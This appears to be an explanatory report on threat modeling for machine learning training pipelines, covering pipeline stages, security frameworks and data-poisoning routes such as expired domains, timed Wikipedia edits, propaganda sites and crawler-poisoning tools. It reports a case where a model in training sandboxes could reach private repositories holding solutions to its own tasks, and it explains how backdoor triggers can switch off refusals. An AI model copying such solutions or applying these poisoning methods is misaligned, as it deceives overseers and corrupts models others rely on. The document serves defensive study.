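# Threat modeling for machine learning training pipelines and data sourcing

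## What a training pipeline contains and what threat modeling asks about it

A training pipeline is the sequence of steps that turns raw data into a machine learning model, along with the code and machines that carry out those steps. For a large language model, the sequence starts with collecting text from the internet and ends with releasing the model's numerical weights. A threat model is a written account of what needs protection, who might attack it, what they can access, and what the developer does about it. Training pipelines need their own threat model because strangers write much of the data that goes into them, and that data shapes how the model behaves.

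### The stages in order

Most developers disclose little about their training data, but two papers give more detail. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) documents six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

A training pipeline starts with data collection. The K2 Team drew its web text from nineteen sources, including Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, legal archives and Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages. It added datasets that other organizations had assembled and about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic (model-generated) text. The models that generated this text, chiefly GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B, mostly came from other developers.

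Labeling attaches judgments to raw items. These may come from people, who write good answers to questions or pick the better of two answers, or from another model. The K2 Team ran classifiers over 7.75 billion web documents to score their quality and sort them by topic. Curation then turns the labeled items into training data through text extraction, filtering, deduplication and rewriting. For K2's web pages, this meant identifying the language, filtering out unwanted web addresses, cleaning individual lines, and removing personal information and duplicates.

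Pretraining takes most of the computing time. The model predicts the next token across trillions of tokens, and the result is a base model that developers can fine-tune or build on. Both teams followed pretraining with a shorter phase on more carefully chosen data. For Olmo 3, this phase used 100 billion tokens, compared with up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining.

Everything after that is post-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as refining the base model for a specific application. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes a version in which annotators mark which of two answers is better, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model.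 Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. The comparisons can also come from Reddit upvotes or another model's judgments.

Reinforcement learning trains the model in an environment, which consists of a task, the tools to attempt it, and a grader that scores the attempt. The grader may be a program that checks the result or a model that compares the answer with a reference. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, one for each group of skills, and merged their weights into a single model. Some of the tasks came from outside vendors, and the copy that specialized in search used the live web during training.

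The order of these last stages varies. Olmo 3 went through fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The largest K2 model went through reinforcement learning first and fine-tuning last. Its fine-tuning examples came mainly from two more outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. The order matters to an attacker because a behaviour planted in the final stage doesn't have to survive any later training.

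At release, developers make the weights available to users, as files or through a hosted service. The K2 Team posted 380 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) and 21.6 terabytes of training data along with the finished models. Anyone can fine-tune the posted weights, so the release can become an input to another team's training pipeline.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Who usually controls it |
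| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collection | Web pages, code, public datasets, model-written text | Raw corpus | The developer picks sources; site owners, dataset publishers and other labs write the content |
| Labeling | Raw items, pairs of answers | Scores, example answers, preference data | Annotation vendors, their workers, judge models |
| Curation | Raw corpus and scores | Training mix | The developer, often with filters that others built |
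| Pretraining | Training mix, training code | Base model, checkpoints | The developer and whoever runs the machines |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Base model, example answers | Instruction-following model | The developer; people or other models write the examples |
| Preference training | Model, preference data | Model tuned to favoured answers | The developer; annotators or judge models make the choices |
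| Reinforcement learning | Model, environments, graders | Model trained on task rewards | The developer, environment vendors, any live service the tasks use |
| Release | Final weights | Published files or a hosted service | The developer, then hosting platforms and downstream users |

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) observe in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, that different organizations often carry out different parts of this work. As a result, often no one has tracked a given piece of text all the way from web page to product.

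### Four questions

Most work in threat modeling is now organized around four questions that Shostack refined between 2006 and 2014 and sets out in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Published frameworks for AI add detail to these questions, mostly by dividing the pipeline into stages.

The first question in threat modeling is "What are we working on?", and a diagram of the pipeline usually answers it. Shostack warns against changing "working on" to "building", because that implies a duty to analyze the whole system, including parts finished long ago. His advice is sensible for a team that is fine-tuning a downloaded model, but a narrow scope can leave the pretraining data unexamined, since the team did not choose that data and probably cannot see it. The team can at least list the downloaded weights as an input and write down what it does not know about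 them.

To answer "What can go wrong?", the team follows the diagram and asks at each arrow who could put something there and how the model would behave afterwards. "What are we going to do about it?" has four kinds of answer. The team can eliminate a risk by dropping a data source, mitigate it with a filter, transfer it to a vendor by contract, or accept it and record why.

The last question is "Did we do a good job?", or a "good enough" job in *What is threat modeling?* from the Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by a group of practitioners. This question is unusually hard to answer for training. A team can show that its filter ran, but it is much harder to show that the finished model contains nothing an attacker planted, because standard tests cover only the behaviour the team thought to test.

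A threat is an action that can cause harm, though Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* notes that some security people use the word for the attacker. An asset is anything whose theft or alteration would hurt the developer or its users, such as the model's weights. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security foundation OWASP, also includes reward functions, since changing the rule that scores answers changes what the model learns. An actor is a person or organization that might interfere, such as the owner of a website that Common Crawl scrapes. A capability is what the actor can do. The site owner can publish any text on those pages but cannot decide which pages survive curation and has no access to the training code.

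A trust boundary is a point where data, code or weights pass from one party's control to another's. *K2-Horizon* describes one that failed without any outsider's involvement. During reinforcement learning, the model's commands ran in sandboxes, which are containers isolated from other systems. Engineers placed a GitHub access token inside the sandboxes so that the model could make more requests to GitHub. By oversight, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where the model could find solutions to its own training tasks. A grader that checks only the result would give a copied solution the same reward as one the model had worked out itself.

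### What an attacker might want

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning does the same by changing the weights or the training process directly. An attacker can use either method for quite different goals.

The crudest poisoning attacks make the model worse overall. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters that added spam filled with words from legitimate email to the training set. The filters then flagged more legitimate messages as spam. Developers usually notice such broad damage because it shows up in routine accuracy figures.

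Targeted poisoning changes one behaviour without affecting the others. For example, a model might give the attacker's preferred answer about a single company and answer every other question normally. The change is always active, so anyone who asks about that company will get the attacker's answer.

A backdoor is attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger, which can be a string, an image pattern or a situation. Triggers work best when they are rare in normal use, because then testers and ordinary users don't set them off by accident.

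Some attackers want to steal training data, which may include personal records or company secrets, or the weights, source code and settings, which can be worth a great deal to a competitor. Much of this is exposed during development. OWASP points out that ordinary programmers usually test on fake data, whereas people who train models have to work with real data.

An attacker may also get code running on the developer's machines, for example through a malicious software library. The attacker can then copy the weights, edit the data or change the grader without needing a cleverly written web page. Vassilev and colleagues leave such intrusions to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies and concentrate on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of learning. That division is reasonable for organizing the literature but works poorly for a pipeline, where outside software often runs right next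 to the training data.

### A small backdoor

Suppose a company trains a model to sort comments into "acceptable" and "abusive", using 50,000 comments labeled by contract workers. One worker adds the meaningless string "cf" to 50 abusive comments and labels them acceptable. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that "cf" counts more toward the label "acceptable" than the abusive content counts toward "abusive".

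The company then tests the model on comments it held back. None of them contains "cf", so accuracy looks normal and the company deploys the model. Anyone who knows the string can then get an abusive comment published by adding "cf" to the end.

The numbers are invented, but researchers used "cf" as a trigger in some of the earliest attacks on language models. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) breaks such attacks into four components, and the example has all of them. The fifty comments are the poison set, inserting "cf" is the trigger function, and the label "acceptable" is the poison behaviour. The fourth component, deployment, includes whether the attacker works through the data or the model, and this attacker worked through the data. The worker or an accomplice has to act both before training, to plant the association, and afterwards, to put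 the trigger into an input. An attack on a generative model can do more harm than getting one comment mislabelled. A trigger phrase might switch off the model's refusals or make a coding assistant suggest insecure code.

The idea is older than language models. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels on those pictures. The trained classifier then assigned any picture with the patch to the class the researchers had chosen.

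### Why training differs from building software

Ordinary software gets its behaviour from code, which someone can read before it ships. Training data affects the product in much the same way, but no one can review it line by line. Reading K2's 7.75 billion web documents at one per second, without sleep, would take about 245 years. The K2 Team looked at random samples and rates that among its most valuable habits. Sampling is good at finding common patterns. For instance, 73 percent of the programming exercises that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for the team ended with "Good luck!", and the team removed the phrase. But sampling is nearly useless for finding something rare. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise every size of model tested. If a collection as large as K2's contained 250 such documents,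 a random sample of 10,000 would have roughly a one in 3,000 chance of including any of them.

Some developers have also decided, for good reasons, not to check all their data. The K2 Team left most of its synthetic pretraining text unverified, arguing that a worked solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of sound tokens and that the few bad ones amount to ordinary noise. That seems right for accidental errors, which are scattered, but an attacker's errors all push the model in the same direction.

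The effect of bad data also appears far from its cause. A faulty line of code often fails when it runs, with an error message that identifies the line, but the behaviour caused by a poisoned pretraining document may surface months later, after several more rounds of training and perhaps in another company's product. Engineers may not notice the problem in the meantime, because a model's behaviour can change a lot while the main measure they watch, the training loss, stays steady. This loss is a running measure of prediction error. Partway through training, one of the smaller K2 models lost about 28 percentage points on a broad knowledge test without any matching jump in the loss. The score recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested, and nothing suggests an attack.

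Repair is expensive too. A team can't delete a bad document from a model's weights the way a programmer deletes a bad line of code, because no single part of the weights corresponds to it. Researchers have approximate methods for removing a document's influence, but exact removal means retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint, as Vassilev and colleagues explain. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole training run for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Producing the base model took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. If the poison came in with the fine-tuning examples, the team can return to the base model and lose little more than a week, but if it came in with the web text, they have to redo most of the work. A team that can't tell which happened has no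 checkpoint it knows is safe.

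## How lifecycle-stage frameworks divide the analysis

Published frameworks list threats that a team can compare with its own pipeline, so that it doesn't have to think of every attack itself. The frameworks differ mainly in how they group threats. Some group them by stage, from data collection to deployment, others by component, such as data, models and software, and a few by what the attacker wants or does. The choice matters because a threat that has its own heading in one framework may not fit clearly under any single heading in another.

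### What each framework sorts by

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by five things: the type of system, the lifecycle stage, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge of the learning process. The system can be predictive, like a spam filter, or generative, like a chatbot. Each attack also has a code. Backdoor poisoning, for example, is NISTAML.023 and counts as an "integrity violation" in both types of system. The taxonomy mostly gives analysts a shared vocabulary, so that two teams that both write NISTAML.023 mean the same attack.

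In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied agencies published *AI Data Security*, which lists the data risks that matter in each of six lifecycle phases. The phases run from planning and design through data collection, model building and testing to deployment and monitoring. A team can look up the risks for the phase it is working on.

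OWASP puts all threats that arise before deployment in one chapter and divides poisoning by what the attacker changes. Data poisoning changes the training data. Development-environment model poisoning changes the weights, code, settings or libraries on the developer's own systems. In supply-chain model poisoning, the developer obtains a trained model that someone else has already manipulated.

OWASP also separates data poisoning by whether the attacker changes the data at the supplier, on its way to the developer, or in storage. This helps an analyst decide where to put a control. For instance, a team can add noise to untrusted training data so that the model doesn't learn a trigger. The noise may work against poison from a supplier, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit the data afterward.

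Security agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Japan and the United States, organized their March 2026 guidance by component. The guidance, NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, has chapters on data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Each chapter lists mitigations and pairs each risk with a key question that a buyer can ask a vendor. For data poisoning, the question is "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" The risks to data and models have NIST codes, but those in the other three chapters do not, probably because the NIST taxonomy leaves ordinary computer intrusions to other catalogues.

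The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the analysis by four components (data, model, application and infrastructure) and two stages, one for making a model and one for using it. It discusses threats and mitigations for each combination. However, the "model generation" stage covers everything from the first scraped page to the last round of post-training, so an analyst learns little about the order of steps within training.

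The coalition argues that other frameworks, including OWASP's, focus on deployed models and neglect the development pipeline. This is no longer true of OWASP's framework, which has a long, detailed chapter on development.

ATLAS, a catalogue from the US non-profit research organization MITRE, sorts threats by the attacker's steps. It lists tactics, the attacker's aims at each step, and techniques, the ways to achieve them. According to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026), MITRE created ATLAS because traditional cybersecurity models don't fully capture the attack paths that AI introduces. MITRE revises the catalogue often, and *ATLAS* (MITRE, 2026) is version 2026.07.

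The ATLAS technique most relevant to training inputs is AI Supply Chain Compromise, which MITRE D3FEND defines as gaining initial access to a system through AI hardware, data and its annotations, AI software, or the model itself. According to the definition, an attacker sometimes needs further access to complete the attack. With a backdoor, the attacker needs a way to give the trained model an input containing the trigger.

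### One dishonest labeler in six frameworks

The contract worker who hid "cf" in 50 abusive comments and labeled them acceptable is a good test case because this person works for a supplier, alters data, and does the damage through the finished model. An ATLAS entry describes the case almost exactly. According to the entry's text, as reproduced on the website PromptRiskDB, companies often hire outside labeling services to build private datasets, and an attacker can poison a dataset by changing the labels those services produce.

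| Framework | Heading for the attack | Suggested controls | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vassilev and colleagues | Backdoor poisoning, an integrity violation | Cleaning the data, reconstructing the trigger, inspecting the model | The index lists only model poisoning under supply chain attacks, so bought labels have no entry there |
| May 2025 data security guidance | Maliciously modified data, in the collection phase | Provenance tracking, digital signatures | Labels that were bad before anyone signed them |
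| OWASP | Data poisoning at the supplier | Records that name the labeling vendor, statistical checks, extra clean data, several models compared | Poison that resembles ordinary data |
| NCSC New Zealand | Data poisoning, with the vendor under third-party services | Quarantine and testing, trusted sources, audit rights | A dishonest worker at a well-run vendor |
| ATLAS, as in PromptRiskDB | AI Supply Chain Compromise, data | Dataset provenance | What later training does to the backdoor |
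| Coalition for Secure AI | Data poisoning, in model generation | Provenance, access controls, integrity checks | The order of steps within training |

Many of these controls check that nobody changed the data after it left the supplier. They don't help here, because writing labels is the worker's job. If the worker poisons a file before the vendor computes its hash (a short fingerprint of the contents), the hash will still match. NCSC New Zealand acknowledges that such checks only compare data with its source. Provenance records can't reveal the first bad label either, but once someone finds one, a record of who labeled what lets the team pull everything else from the same worker.

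A second reader would help more. The Coalition for Secure AI recognizes that human reviewers may introduce errors on purpose, and it recommends two-person review for the code that defines a model's architecture, but it doesn't list the same control for labels. OWASP comes closer in its advice on AI agents, which recommends that different people write, review and deploy human-feedback datasets. Anyone who reads one of the 50 comments will see abuse labeled as acceptable, but few people will read one. If a reviewer checks 1,000 of the company's 50,000 comments at random, the sample has about a 64 percent chance of containing at least one of the 50.

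Even then, the reviewer may take a wrong label for an honest mistake. NCSC New Zealand lists inaccurate labeling under "low-quality or biased data", with no NIST code because it is unintentional. The correct heading therefore depends on whether the worker was tired or was paid to mislabel. A reviewer who assumes tiredness will fix only that label, leaving up to 49 poisoned comments in place. It would be safer to check the rest of that worker's batch before choosing a heading.

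The headings can also mislead an analyst who starts with a model that behaves oddly. The eight-nation guidance describes hidden triggers as a form of model poisoning in its chapter on models, and gives the codes NISTAML.011, .026 and .051. In the NIST index, all three refer to attacks on the model itself. The code for backdoor poisoning, .023, appears only in the guidance's chapter on data. An analyst who follows the model chapter's codes could spend a long time checking the weights for tampering before considering the training labels.

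OWASP covers detection in the most detail. One of its methods, activation clustering, groups training items by the patterns they produce inside the model, because items with a trigger may form their own group. Another, Reject on Negative Impact, drops items that make the model perform worse. It would probably let the worker's comments through, since they barely affect accuracy on ordinary comments. OWASP also warns that a skilled attacker can make poisoned items blend in.

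OWASP also suggests splitting the training set at random, training a model on each part, and ignoring any model whose answers differ from the rest. With five models, each would receive about ten of the worker's comments. If ten are enough to plant the trigger, all five models will give the same wrong answer, and the comparison won't detect the attack. Splitting the data by worker would suit this threat better, because only one model would then learn from the dishonest worker's comments.

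### Order and suppliers

The main advantage of dividing the analysis by stage is that an analyst can trace what happens to an attack after it enters the pipeline. A backdoor in the fine-tuning examples would have to survive two more rounds of training in Olmo 3 but none in the largest K2 model, where fine-tuning came last. A list of components would miss this difference because it would have the same entry, "example answers", for both models.

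Stages also show how late a team can still act. If the company keeps its training environment separate from the systems where it prepares data, it can test the data again before it enters the training environment. OWASP points out that this test can catch poison that entered at the supplier or during preparation.

Dividing the analysis by component makes it easier to see who supplies what. A labeling company might provide training labels, preference comparisons and the test set. In a stage-by-stage analysis, the company would appear in three places, perhaps in documents by three different people, each of whom might consider it a small risk. The combined risk is larger because the company also supplies the test set that should reveal problems in its other data. NCSC New Zealand warns that a comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned too, but a team will apply that warning only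 if it notices that both datasets come from the same supplier.

A component list has a weakness too, because teams tend to fill it in only once. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes attackers who publish a legitimate component, wait for people to adopt it, then release a malicious update. They do this because buyers often examine a component most closely when they first consider it. The entry concerns published software, models and datasets, but a labeler could do much the same by working honestly through the trial period and then mislabeling data. An approval in the supplier column should therefore have a date and apply to specific batches.

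Both approaches have trouble with an attack that begins in one stage and takes effect in another. Suppose someone publishes web pages that pair a rare string with helpful answers to dangerous requests. After pretraining, the string makes no visible difference because the base model only continues text and hasn't yet learned to refuse such requests. Post-training then teaches the model to refuse, but the string may switch those refusals off if the association from the web pages has survived.

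In a stage-based analysis, the pretraining team would test its model and find an ordinary base model. The post-training team would check its examples and correctly find nothing wrong with them. A component-based analysis wouldn't help much either. The entry for data would list text from a familiar archive, and the entry for the model would list a base model the company trained itself, but neither entry would have a place to record the connection between the two.

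The simplest remedy is to record, for every threat, the stage where the attacker acts, the stage where the effect appears, and the supplier involved. For the dishonest labeler, the entry would list labeling, deployment and the labeling company. For the web pages, it would list collection, post-training and whoever runs the sites. The team can use the second stage to decide when to test, since testing for a switched-off refusal makes sense only after the model has learned to refuse.

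### Which phases attacks reach

In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) made a grid to connect 13 attacker tactics from ATLAS with seven phases of machine learning. They read the ATLAS description of each tactic and its techniques, and ticked a phase wherever the wording pointed to it, such as "trained" for training.

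Testing and inference (running the finished model) have 11 ticks each, training has 10 and data collection has 8. Preprocessing and feature engineering (turning raw data into model inputs) have 5 each, and monitoring has 3. The researchers conclude that testing, inference and training are the most affected phases and that defenders should prioritize them.

The grid is too coarse to support that advice. A tick means that a tactic has some connection to a phase, but doesn't show how often attackers have used it there. Reconnaissance, which can be as simple as reading a company's published papers, counts as much as poisoning the data. The grid also lists broad tactics rather than specific techniques, so an analyst can't look up which phases label tampering affects. It has no columns for labeling, pretraining or any part of post-training, although one of the paper's summaries names pretraining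 among the most vulnerable phases. The researchers caution that a gap in the grid doesn't mean a phase is safe, because the grid reflects only the attacks they examined.

Another part of the same study shows that a stage-based method can easily omit how long a flaw persists. The researchers tagged each flaw and attack with a single phase, the earliest at which someone could trigger it. Two security professionals checked the tags and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also recorded the software layer each flaw abuses and the system or network surface it ends up compromising, but not how long it lasts or in which later phase it does its damage.

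### Lists without likelihoods

All of these frameworks list threats without giving the likelihood of each one. This is a practical problem for a small team, which can't act on every entry and sees the same kind of entry for a dishonest labeler as for a malicious download. NCSC New Zealand reports that attackers are already poisoning training data but gives no rate. PromptRiskDB lists the data version of AI Supply Chain Compromise as "realized", the ATLAS rating for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. But that entry covers public datasets as well as labeling services, so the rating doesn't show that a labeler has ever carried out such an attack.

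Counting known attacks doesn't solve the problem, because the totals partly reflect what researchers found interesting. Of the 93 attack scenarios that Foundjem and colleagues collected, 55 came from research papers. The team also trained a model to score the severity of software flaws. Its scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the standard industry ratings, but some agreement was inevitable because the team had used those ratings to build the model's training scores. The correlation with the recorded costs of 87 AI incidents, which is better evidence, was 0.58. Severity is also different from likelihood, and a score for software flaws is little help in predicting whether a contractor will cheat.

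The eight-nation guidance answers the objection by advising organizations to prioritize measures based on their own risk assessments. Vassilev and colleagues likewise decline to recommend how much risk to accept, because it depends so heavily on the application. This is a good answer where harm is concerned, since a company that sorts comments knows better than any government agency how much harm results from publishing an abusive one.

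A company's own records are a poor guide to how likely a threat is. If it has never caught a dishonest labeler, it can't tell whether there were none or whether it missed them. Agencies that receive reports from many organizations can better estimate how often such incidents happen, and even a rough ranking would help.

Until someone publishes one, a team can reasonably start with the measures that are easiest to adopt. NCSC New Zealand notes that model file formats that can't carry executable code rarely have significant downsides, so a team can adopt them without knowing how common malicious files are. Training several models to compare their answers takes far more resources, and the agencies accept that it may not be practical for lower-risk systems. For the company with the comment filter, having a second person check a sample of each worker's labels would be an easier place to start.

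## How attackers get content into collected training data

Most research on data poisoning assumes that the attacker can already change the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider could do this without guessing which parts of the web a developer will collect. One works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, and the other on copies of sites that anyone can edit. Attackers can also add content less precisely by uploading a dataset, running websites or using the developer's product.

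### Lists of addresses

Publishers often distribute large image datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million image addresses with captions. Distributing the images directly would be expensive and raise copyright and privacy problems. In split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces the image at an address after the publisher has made the list, so later users download a different image from the one the publisher saw.

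The attacker needs control of a web address listed in the dataset, and the cheapest way to get it is to buy a domain name that its owner has let expire. Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets and found expired domains in all of them. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on its release day in August 2022, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 percent of its images for less than $1,000.

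To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and logged the requests. They returned only error messages, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The researchers tested the effect by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025 percent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training an image model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60 percent of the time. A second test, which tried to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The buyer of a domain can't change the captions, so the researchers had to find images whose captions already suited the attack. They also looked for signs that someone had done this before, but the only suspicious domain belonged to a reseller that answered every image request with an advertisement.

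A publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a hash of each image next to its address, so that download software can discard any image that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now include these hashes (Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, and four from LAION). The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes, and in October 2023 OffSecML's *Practical Poisoning of Web Scale Training Datasets* still found cheap expired domains for sale.

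One reason to leave the hash check off is that it discards many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites often resize or re-encode their images, which changes the hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can design an image to fool it.

### Snapshots of editable sites

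Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to scrape the live site and offers regular snapshots instead. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps whatever was on the page when the software copied it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page just before it is copied, which requires good timing but no money or special access.

An attacker can fairly easily predict when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy a given article. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so if it reached an article seven hours into the last snapshot, it will reach it about seven hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could place an edit, on average, within an hour of when the article is copied. About 32 percent of reversions take longer than an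 hour.

The researchers estimated the success rate from past edit records, without making any edits themselves. They counted an edit only if it came before the earliest time the software could have copied the page, and they weighted it by the chance that nobody would revert it before the latest possible time. With the best timing, 6.5 percent of malicious edits would have entered the snapshot. The estimate was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages studied, and reached 25.3 percent in one. The 6.5 percent figure is more useful as the chance that a single edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, because the site would block an account that made so many edits. An attacker targeting one article can keep trying if an edit fails.

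Wikipedia could copy articles into each snapshot in random order over 24 hours. Editors take about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so this would protect roughly 89.5 percent of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in that time. Editors would catch about 90 percent of the edits they eventually revert within a day, compared with 50 percent within five minutes. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

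Neither measure stops an edit that looks legitimate. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) describes Wikipedia contributors who regularly cited a network of pro-Kremlin websites. If editors don't object, the resulting text will enter every Wikipedia snapshot, regardless of timing.

### Datasets from strangers

Anyone with an account on a public dataset hub can upload a dataset. This gives an attacker more control than buying an expired domain, because the uploader writes the labels as well as the content and can publish a valid hash of the poisoned file. Making a dataset that developers want to use is harder. If a developer does use it, the poison can spread to other datasets, because publishers often build new datasets from existing ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for instance, consists almost entirely of images from a larger LAION list.

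Fully vetting public datasets is impractical for any single organization, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program on backdoors. Attackers could therefore plausibly get content into training data through public datasets, but the evidence that they do is weak. NCSC New Zealand includes a case study on malicious model files on sharing platforms. Its case study on data poisoning mentions several affected organizations but doesn't identify a dataset or explain how the poisoned data got in.

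### Websites published in bulk

An attacker can also publish a great deal of text and wait for crawlers to collect it. The attacker doesn't need a website, because they can post in comment sections, which *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found on 3.4 percent of crawled pages. The best-known operation is the Pravda network, the group of pro-Kremlin sites that turned up on Wikipedia. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, puts the network's output at more than 3.6 million articles in 2024.

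Some of this material has reached Common Crawl, a major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl contained 37 articles from the network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a directory of its pages, which makes them easy for crawlers to find.

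Content in Common Crawl may not reach any model's training data, because developers filter the archive first. To look for traces in a finished model, the lab gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentences of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the lab tested older material. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

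Other operations had less success. The lab couldn't get the model to reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian campaign called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or the model may have trained on them without memorizing them. Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese sites, mostly failed because its pages load their text with JavaScript. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived empty pages.

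Ordinary state media contribute more text to training data than any of these operations, at least in some languages. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

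The researchers then gave an existing model extra training on such material. After 6,400 documents, almost 80 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The experiment shows that the material can change a model, but it used the material in concentrated form at the end of training. In a normal pretraining run, the same documents would be mixed with far more text from other sources.

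The mix of sources can also change without an attack. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that state media supplied only 0.19 percent of the 2025 English pages in FineWeb, a dataset built from Common Crawl. But 93 percent of those state media pages came from outlets whose governments control what they publish, up from 39 percent in 2013. Much of the recent rise happened because independent public broadcasters began to opt out of crawling while most controlled outlets stayed in.

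### Effects that come from live search

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a page can affect an answer without entering the training data. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating it within 24 hours. They almost certainly found the page by searching, because no developer trains and releases a large model in a day, although Schneier presents the case as poisoned training data.

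The same confusion affects the debate over the Pravda network. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 percent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes that report for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. In its own test of four chatbots, 5 percent of the 416 answers supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site.

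Nearly all of those citations came in response to narrow questions that reputable sources had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information, and they saw little sign of deliberate manipulation. This explanation is convincing for live search but tells us less about training, because the test took place in April 2025, only months after Common Crawl began archiving the English site in quantity.

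In a more recent test, the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models and found that about one in six supported claims from a sanctioned Russian organization, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). This figure also doesn't show whether the models learned the claims in training or found them through search. The difference matters because a developer can block a site from search immediately but may have to retrain a model to remove what it learned from that site.

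### Site owners who poison crawlers

Anyone with a website can use a tool to feed crawlers bad content, and some site owners do, often to protest against companies that train on their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied three such tools. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Poison Fountain supplies readable text and code with deliberate mistakes, and the researchers found defects in 66.5 percent of its code samples.

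Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one Nepenthes page in FineWeb. The real numbers are probably higher, since the 564 came from only three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. In experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but they all taught the model the same trigger. The mistakes these tools produce are scattered across many subjects, so they are more likely to act as noise.

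Artists have a more focused tool, Nightshade, which alters images before they go online. Fewer than 100 altered images can corrupt how the image generator Stable Diffusion XL responds to a particular prompt, although later research found that simple processing, such as enlarging the images, weakens protections of this kind. The web services company Cloudflare also sends unwanted crawlers to generated pages, but according to a report quoted in *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025), it fills those pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation.

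### The product's own users

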